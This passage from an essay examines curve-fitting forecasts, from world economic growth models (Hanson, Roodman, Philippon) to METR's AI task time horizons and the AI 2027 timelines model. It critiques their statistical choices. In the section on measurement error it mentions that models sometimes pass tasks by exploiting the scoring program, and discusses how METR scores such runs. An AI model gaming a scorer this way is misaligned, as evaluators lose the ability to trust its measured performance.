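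The sum needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to make the industrial revolution gradual enough, but the CES formula does not. The CES formula replaces two modest speed-ups, of about 15-fold and 4-fold, with a single speed-up of nearly 150-fold, and reduces the current doubling time from 15 years to 6.3. Both changes shorten the forecast. Finney doubted the 6.3-year figure and thought the sum's figures of 58 or 15 years looked more reasonable.

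Hanson forecast a doubling time of "weeks, not years" in his March 2000 abstract, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, before he changed the data. In April, he announced that he had brought in newer estimates of prehistoric population. These lengthened the doubling time for hunting from 130,000 years to 224,000, but the forecast was still in weeks. By May his range was 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, or nine to 16 days, so the "days" in the December abstract may be little more than a change of unit. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecast more loosely that the economy would double every month or faster.

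The two formulas fit past data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but the longest doubling time from one is about 160 times the shortest from the other.

### Christiano's list of doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, sees more gradual acceleration in the same history. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using a De Long series without the allowance for better products. The table's last column shows what a constant doubling ratio of 0.55, the average through 1975, would give.

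| Doubling ended | Years taken | Ratio to previous doubling | Years at a constant ratio of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.60 | 549 |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.33 | 301 |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.50 | 165 |
| 1900 | 40 | 0.40 | 91 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1960 | 20 | 0.50 | 27 |
| 1975 | 15 | 0.75 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 | 1.33 | 8 |

If each doubling after 1975 had taken 0.55 times as long as the one before, all of them together would have taken about 18 years. A forecaster who extended the pattern would therefore have put the singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, near 1993. The next doubling took 20 years instead of the predicted eight, ending two years after the forecast singularity.

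Adding that one slow doubling raises the average ratio to 0.61 and moves the singularity to about 2027. Shortening the first doubling from 1,000 years to 700 would move the 1993 date by only about two years. The singularity date depends mostly on the last doubling or two, so a long history supports it less than it appears to.

Christiano thought that acceleration would eventually resume, but he did not calculate a singularity date this way. He sketched a path on which the economy doubles in the 20 years to 2025, then in ten years, then in five, and is doubling every six months by 2043. He had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. More broadly, he forecast that within 20 to 80 years world output would be doubling every few years.

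A reader objected that the fastest growth may already be over. The world economy grew about six percent a year in 1965 and about 3.5 percent three doublings later, and the reader knew of no earlier fall that large over three doublings. Christiano had argued in the post that extending 40 years of slowing growth indefinitely is at least as speculative as expecting growth to accelerate again. His argument is a reasonable warning about very long forecasts, but it doesn't help choose between 2025 and 2075.

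### A single hyperbola

A forecaster who thinks that growth has been accelerating all along can fit one hyperbola to the whole series:

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

This is the curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to computing data, with −B in place of λ, so the doubling ratio is 2^(−B). T is the date of the singularity, s sets the scale, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy raises its growth rate. The growth rate at time t is g = 1/(B(T − t)), so the singularity is 1/(Bg) years away.

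In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population. When Hanson fitted one to his world output data in 2000, its singularity, the point where the curve goes to infinity, fell in 2004. The average error was 10 percent, far worse than for his growth-mode models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperbola, which has three adjustable constants, while each of his models has eight.

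The singularity date also depends on which centuries the analyst uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates a relationship equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Under that relationship, growth between AD 0 and 500 implies a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implies one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies one in the late twentieth century.

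### Roodman's model with random shocks

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a hyperbolic model with a proper treatment of chance. He wrote the technical paper in June 2020 together with a plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The paper reappeared on a preprint server in 2026, but its data still end in 2019. His equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

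Y is world output. The term with s is output that people reinvest to produce more, and it makes growth accelerate when B is above zero. The term with δ (delta) is a steady loss or gain. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is one step of a random walk and σ (sigma) sets the size of the steps.

In Roodman's model, a shock changes output itself and therefore all later growth, whereas the errors that Nagy and colleagues allowed for in computing data eventually fade and the series returns to its curve. A plague in Roodman's model can delay an industrial revolution by centuries. He simulated 20 histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. Output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it had not done so by AD 5000.

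Roodman chose the form of the shocks to make the mathematics tractable. If X is Y^(−B), then X follows a process that mathematicians and finance researchers had already studied, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. An exact formula gives the probability of any later value, whether the next data point is nine years away or 5,000. This choice required him to tie the size of the shocks to B, and he warns that this may misstate how random history was.

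Roodman's preferred fit uses data from 10,000 BC onward. It estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling tends to take about 32 percent less time than the one before. Projecting from 2019 output, the model gives a median singularity date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make a singularity merely possible, but if the equation is right, the fitted probability of never reaching one is about 1 in 10^69.

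He also tried other data:

| Data | B | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BC, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, one point per year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with ancient output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with ancient output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
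| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's figures, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The fit to data ending in 2000 puts the singularity 31 years ahead, in 2031. Adding data through 2019 moves the date to 2047, still 28 years ahead, because growth in those years was slower than the model predicted.

With a B of 0.55 and 28 years left until the singularity, the hyperbola implies output growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, against an actual average of about 3.6 percent since 2000. A forecaster who kept the same B but started from the actual growth rate would put the singularity around 2069.

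Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, compared its predictions with what followed, and reported runs of errors in the same direction. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated histories, and all four data points since 1990 were low. These runs suggest that the margin of 16 years is too narrow.

The model does much worse on output per person, which is closer to productivity. When Roodman fitted it to world output per person, and separately to income in France, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

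He still takes the acceleration seriously because ordinary economic theory can produce it. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises fourfold, to 4. If people reinvest at the same rate, each input grows by 4 units over the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

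Robert Solow's standard model avoids this result by assuming that technology and labor grow at fixed rates regardless of output. In Roodman's view, the model therefore assumes steady growth rather than explaining it. But the example shows only that acceleration is possible, since the outcome depends on how productive the reinvestment is.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because innovations take time to spread and people change their behavior as circumstances change. When he added natural resources that production uses up to his model, simulated output took off and then collapsed. He reads the singularity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could move sharply in either direction.

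### Output figures made from population estimates

Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for world output in 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income at 1990 prices. Between the few early dates with income estimates, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population, so his ancient output series mostly reflects population. The series also moves in the wrong direction in at least one period. It shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

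De Long estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship between the two that he had observed from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. By his estimates, income per person rose from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years AD. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453 over the same period.

The data behind Hanson's hunting mode are weaker still. He starts with ten thousand people two million years ago, which is geneticists' estimate of the breeding population that modern humans descend from. Roodman notes that many other humans may have been alive at the time. Hanson's next figure, half a million people, appears to come from an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the population density in the original source by the inhabited area and got 9.65 million. That is more than twice the population in 10,000 BC, which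 would mean the hunting population shrank.

Roodman answers doubts about the ancient data by arguing that errors in it barely affect his projected date. When he raised or lowered the oldest values by a factor of 2.7, and later values by progressively less, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is good evidence that the date doesn't depend on the level of ancient output, but weaker evidence about whether growth was accelerating in ancient times, because he moved all the early points in the same direction.

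### Dependence on the industrial revolution

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel asked whether the acceleration appears before modern times at all. He agreed that world growth sped up between about 1600 and 1950, but he found the earlier data very noisy, and constant growth rates seemed to fit them better than a hyperbola. If so, the industrial revolution may have been a one-off change, after which growth settled at a new rate.

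In a comment on the post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested only the hyperbola in which B equals 1 and the growth rate doubles whenever output does. Rejecting that hyperbola does not rule out a smaller B, such as Roodman's own 0.55. But Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that advanced statistics may offer no more insight than a verbal argument.

Roodman is right about B, but Garfinkel's doubt still matters. If the older data can't distinguish between the two histories, the case for repeated acceleration depends largely on one well-recorded episode. Hanson's method has the same weakness, since it needs several comparable transitions to predict the size of the next.

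### Evidence that productivity grows by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) questions whether productivity growth is even exponential. He models total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain, as rising by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

American total factor productivity (TFP), set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was an annual growth rate of 2.5 percent at first, but only 1.25 percent once TFP had reached 2, about 40 years later. At the same pace, the next doubling, from 2 to 4, would take 80 years. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is therefore 2, compared with 0.55 in Christiano's list through 1975.

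Philippon fitted the exponential and additive models to American data for 1947–1983 and compared their forecasts with TFP from 1984 to 2019. The exponential forecast was too high and the additive one was close. In a related test of rolling forecasts, he simulated economies with exponential growth to see how often chance alone would give the additive model as large an advantage as it had in the real data. This happened in about 2 percent of simulations, or 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's. A hyperbola, which predicts rising growth rates, would presumably have overshot by more.

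These results don't directly contradict Roodman's, because world output also grows with population and capital. They matter more for automation, because a machine that does a worker's job should raise output per worker.

Philippon's model allows for acceleration, but only in steps. The yearly increase in TFP rose around 1930 in the United States, and British income data back to 1500 suggest earlier steps around 1650 and 1830. He connects the steps with major technologies such as electricity. If AI were another such technology, the yearly increase would rise again, but his model gives no way to predict when.

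### From world growth to automated tasks

Neither Hanson's model nor Roodman's includes a measure of automation. Hanson suggested that the next growth mode might begin when computers replace most human labor, and took a date in the mid-2020s from Moravec's and Kurzweil's work on hardware. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. Both added these explanations after fitting their curves, so past output is not independent evidence about what AI will be able to do.

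Nordhaus looked for more direct signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He reasoned that cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy only if people and firms can readily substitute it for other goods and inputs. In that case, capital should earn a growing share of income and productivity growth should pick up. If substitution is difficult, slowly improving parts of the economy hold back the rest, however cheap computing becomes. His tests suggested that a singularity was not near. The tests could detect widespread automation once it affected the national accounts, but probably not the automation of a single occupation.

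A forecast of world growth can't show when a particular task will be automated. Even if output began to double every year, the growth rate would not show which jobs machines had taken over. A firm can also automate a task completely without any visible effect on world output. If a task accounts for 0.1 percent of the world's production costs and machines make it free, output rises by roughly 0.1 percent, about as much as the world economy grows in ten days.

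## Fitting curves to the length of tasks AI completes

METR's series of time horizons begins only in 2019, much later than the records of world output and computing costs, but many recent forecasts extrapolate from it.

METR estimates a doubling time from test results in two steps. For each AI model, it fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a person, and reads the model's time horizon off the curve. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates.

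### A time horizon for each model

The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 small pieces of software work, 157 longer problems in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and five research-engineering tasks of about eight hours each. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

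Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

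With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 94% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 120 hours | 20% |

The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in this example is a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. A forecaster who requires an 80 percent success rate therefore starts from a horizon more than three doublings shorter.

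A model can also succeed every time at some tasks close to its 50 percent horizon and fail every time at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes its estimates, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

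### A doubling time for the series

The second curve is an ordinary regression line:

ln h = b₀ + b₁d

d is the model's release date, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by b₁. METR fits the line only to models that were at the frontier when they came out, so this is a record series, with the weaknesses that record series of computer chips have.

The regression treats each of METR's estimates of h as exact. It gives an early GPT-4, whose 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, the same weight as Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

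### The choice of window

METR (2026) published doubling times for three windows when it introduced the new suite. The last column of the table uses each one to project growth from 16 hours to a work-month of 167 hours, which takes about 3.4 doublings.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
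| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 665 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 443 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 300 days |

If the frontier stood at 16 hours in May 2026, these rates put the one-month horizon in March 2028, July 2027 or March 2027. METR's 95 percent interval for the middle rate is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month horizon 362 to 545 days after May 2026. That range excludes the dates from both other windows, so the interval understates how much the forecast depends on the choice of window.

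Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

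*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect the fast rate to end. It links the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a sizable share of those budgets. Like Moore in 1975, the post gives a reason for the slope to change, though its timing is a guess.

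The choice of tasks also changed the trend. For models since 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent, which steepened the fitted line. The doubling time for models since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and carried over their old estimates. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

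A doubling may also represent a bigger improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises almost linearly outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

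In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is 4.1 doublings, about three of which fell within Fithian's flat stretch, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may have been unusually easy. But growth stayed fast after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025. The horizon reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

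### Errors in the measured horizons

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The interval for its task length, 5 to 66 hours, spans about 3.7 doublings, which is more than the increase from 16 hours to a work-month. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

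The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. The suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, so it has few tasks that a strong model fails, and the data barely constrain the model's success curve for long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its other choices affect the results. It had just corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The January doubling times predate this correction. The table shows how further changes affect the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

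| Method | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| Same slope β for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving the model extra successes counterintuitively lowers its horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success at very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the failures allows a steeper curve and a shorter horizon.

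METR also tested how well each type of curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate of a little over eight hours.

Errors in the human times can give too long a horizon to a model that completes the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Suppose several tasks take eight hours, and METR records one of them at four hours and another at 16. The second ends up among the longest tasks in the suite, so the longest recorded tasks tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated.

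To estimate the size of this bias, METR added more random error to the times, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, but METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60 percent.

The estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks mostly because they exclude the five public research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these five that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and scored 100 percent on another, up from 25 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised solutions. The high scores may be genuine, but a handful of tasks moved the estimate by almost five hours.

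These adjustments change the slope of the line as well as its level, because they shorten the newest horizon much more than most earlier ones. From GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, a rise to 12 hours six months later implies a doubling about every three and a half months. A rise to 7 hours 11 minutes implies one about every six months. (GPT-5's figure predates the March correction, so both rates are rough.)

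METR must also choose how to score cheating, since models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and reviewers then decide whether to change their scores. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two successes by cheating and four failures. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if METR discards those runs and 60 percent if they count as successes. If β is 0.6 and cheating has a similar effect at other task lengths, the corresponding horizons are about 6, 12 and 24 hours.

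METR recognised that it needed longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its task suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest evaluation in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Because the tasks changed again, a forecaster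 cannot simply add the new horizons to the old trend line.

### Four shapes through the same data

The standard METR line assumes exponential growth. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested whether the data support that assumption by replacing the two stages with one Bayesian model that estimates everything together.

Moss used item response theory, which researchers developed for exams. A student who correctly answers 10 hard questions may know more than one who correctly answers 15 easy ones, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In Moss's version, AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

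Ability on this scale corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so if ability rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. Moss also tried a quadratic, in which growth keeps speeding up, a power law, which can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve. All four curves fitted the past data almost equally well but gave very different dates for when the 50 percent horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures model, where it marks a fully automated programmer.

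| Path of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

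The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the linear curve does, and a 125-year horizon 31 months before. The longer horizon is about 10.6 doublings beyond the shorter one. The linear curve completes those doublings in 46 months, which matches Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. The quadratic takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. Moss points out that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the times humans take on the tasks as exact.

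Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher starts with a range of plausible values, which the data then narrow or shift. Here the data barely changed the range for the singularity's date, so any date estimated from them mostly reflects the researcher's starting assumption.

The power-law fit excluded growth slower than exponential. But that result holds only among power-law curves, because the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, fitted about as well.

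A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law with slight acceleration would fit the whole range best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores still differed very little. However, the longer series has a visible kink around mid-2024 that none of the smooth curves follows well. Moss did not fit a piecewise exponential, the obvious candidate for such a series.

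The post's other claim, that METR overstates horizons at 80 percent success by about a factor of ten, is weaker. Moss distinguished the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the rate on a random task of that length. The second rate is lower because very hard tasks reduce the average more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80 percent horizon was about 110 minutes under the first definition and about 5 minutes under the second.

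METR had put that horizon at 42 minutes. Its staff answered that their method comes closer to the second definition, and Moss withdrew the statement that it measures the first. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, and his 80 percent horizons for recent models were twice METR's rather than a tenth of them. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty, which is plausible because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. On the linear curve, Moss's stricter definition delays the forecast date of the one-month horizon by 20 months.

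### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to METR's older data and concluded that growth would slow, whereas some other forecasters expect it to accelerate. They placed the curve's inflection point, where it stops steepening and begins to flatten, on 6 June 2025.

This date depends on how they measured error. METR fitted its line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value counts as the same error for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. On the old suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. Predicting twice the true value for both would give errors of 5.4 and 173 minutes, and after squaring, the second counts about a thousand times as much as the first.

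The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and the years when the horizon was seconds or minutes have almost no effect on it. Between April and November 2025, horizons rose by roughly similar amounts, from 94 minutes for o3 to 173 minutes. A sigmoid is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit places the inflection point in that period.

Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling, but a sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here falls in early June. The nearest measured horizons are 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the fitted value in early June must be roughly 100 to 110 minutes. That puts the ceiling at 200 to 220 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

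Later models exceeded it almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in their data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same older suite. The interval around that estimate was wide (110 to 1,268 minutes), so this one result could have been luck. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the new suite.

The change of suite explains only part of that gap. GPT-5's estimate rose 55 percent between the suites, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6 is above that on METR's standard method and on private tasks alone, and just below it, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with the additional adjustment for errors in human times. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview makes the ceiling even harder to defend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model an 80 percent horizon of four hours, so its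 50 percent horizon must be longer.

The sigmoid had fitted METR's older data much better than the exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid was fitted to minimise this score and has one more constant, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise a different score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

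Their two-part model, which separates basic training from reasoning, levels off later. It puts the inflection for basic training in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026, and its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. A forecaster can reject the three-and-a-half-hour ceiling without rejecting this model.

METR does not fit a logistic curve to the horizons because it has seen no slowdown and because data from the early part of such a curve barely constrain its ceiling. Ge and colleagues' result illustrates the second problem. For the same reason, METR cannot rule out a ceiling within the next few doublings.

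### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a second series on the ability of AI systems, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI describes the highest scores over time with two straight lines that meet in April 2024, and the second line is steeper.

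The break falls near the start of the window in which METR's trend is fastest. The two series cover many of the same models, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

The method behind the index places models and benchmarks on a common scale, where the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty determines the expected benchmark score. The zero and the size of a point are conventions. Adding 100 to every value on the index would preserve the differences between models but change which values are twice others. A rise from 83 to 166 is therefore not a doubling of ability, and a straight line on the index has no doubling time.

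A forecaster can convert points into time horizons only by comparing models that have both. Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Epoch AI's rate since late 2024 is 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure since 2023. The agreement is weak evidence because the rule comes from the models METR tested, and it may not hold for stronger ones.

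The same article reports a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That would be a doubling every 111 days, but the two rates cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

The conversion also depends on which benchmarks go into the score. Astra is two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index, which by the rule of thumb gives it a horizon about 30 percent longer. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and on Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. If the same rule applied to that index, Astra's horizon would be about a third shorter than Fable 5.1's.

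A claim of acceleration on such an index also needs a baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

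METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, so the ratio may not apply to the best models from all companies. The figure of 1.9 also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents the same gain as one lower down. If points at the top are easier to earn, steady progress would look like acceleration.

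## Forecasts that assume each doubling comes faster

METR's data fit a constant doubling time and a shrinking one almost equally well, so a forecaster who assumes a doubling ratio below 1 has to argue for it. *AI 2027* made such arguments widely known. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. None of its authors had 2027 as their median estimate, but they considered it plausible and published a timelines model in support.

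### The AI 2027 timelines model

The model estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Its simpler version extends METR's 80 percent time horizon until it reaches the length the forecaster takes to indicate a superhuman coder. The modelers gave roughly 40 percent probability to an exponential curve and 40 percent to a superexponential one, where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

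They published no equation for the superexponential curve, but titotal worked one out from their description. It is equivalent to

H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the length of the first doubling, and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before, so the doubling ratio is 1 − α. With the central values of H₀ = 15 minutes, T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The simulations drew T₀ from a distribution with an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months, but originally kept H₀ and α fixed.

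The forecasters disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland chose 10 years, to allow for the ways METR's tasks are easier than real work, and a colleague chose 1.5 months. The table shows how that choice changes the forecast date, counting a month as 167 working hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
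|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |

An 80-fold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only eight on the other.

The model then adds the effect of AI on AI research. It assumes that algorithmic research already runs at about 1.1 times its 2024 speed and will run much faster by the time superhuman coders arrive, so each simulated day counts as more than a day of progress. Doublings therefore come faster over time even on the curve labelled "exponential". On the superexponential curve, they speed up both for this reason and because the curve itself assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last.

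### The AI Futures model and its most sensitive parameter

In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model ties the time horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of the date. It extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then simulates the growth of effective compute, which can slow when companies run short of chips, energy or investment, and speed up when AI helps with the research.

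The modelers call the doubling ratio in this model the "doubling difficulty growth factor", or d. If d is 0.9, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent fewer orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute than the one before. The default is 0.92, and a faster group of settings, designed to produce a 2027 scenario, uses 0.85. Users can also set d to 1 or higher.

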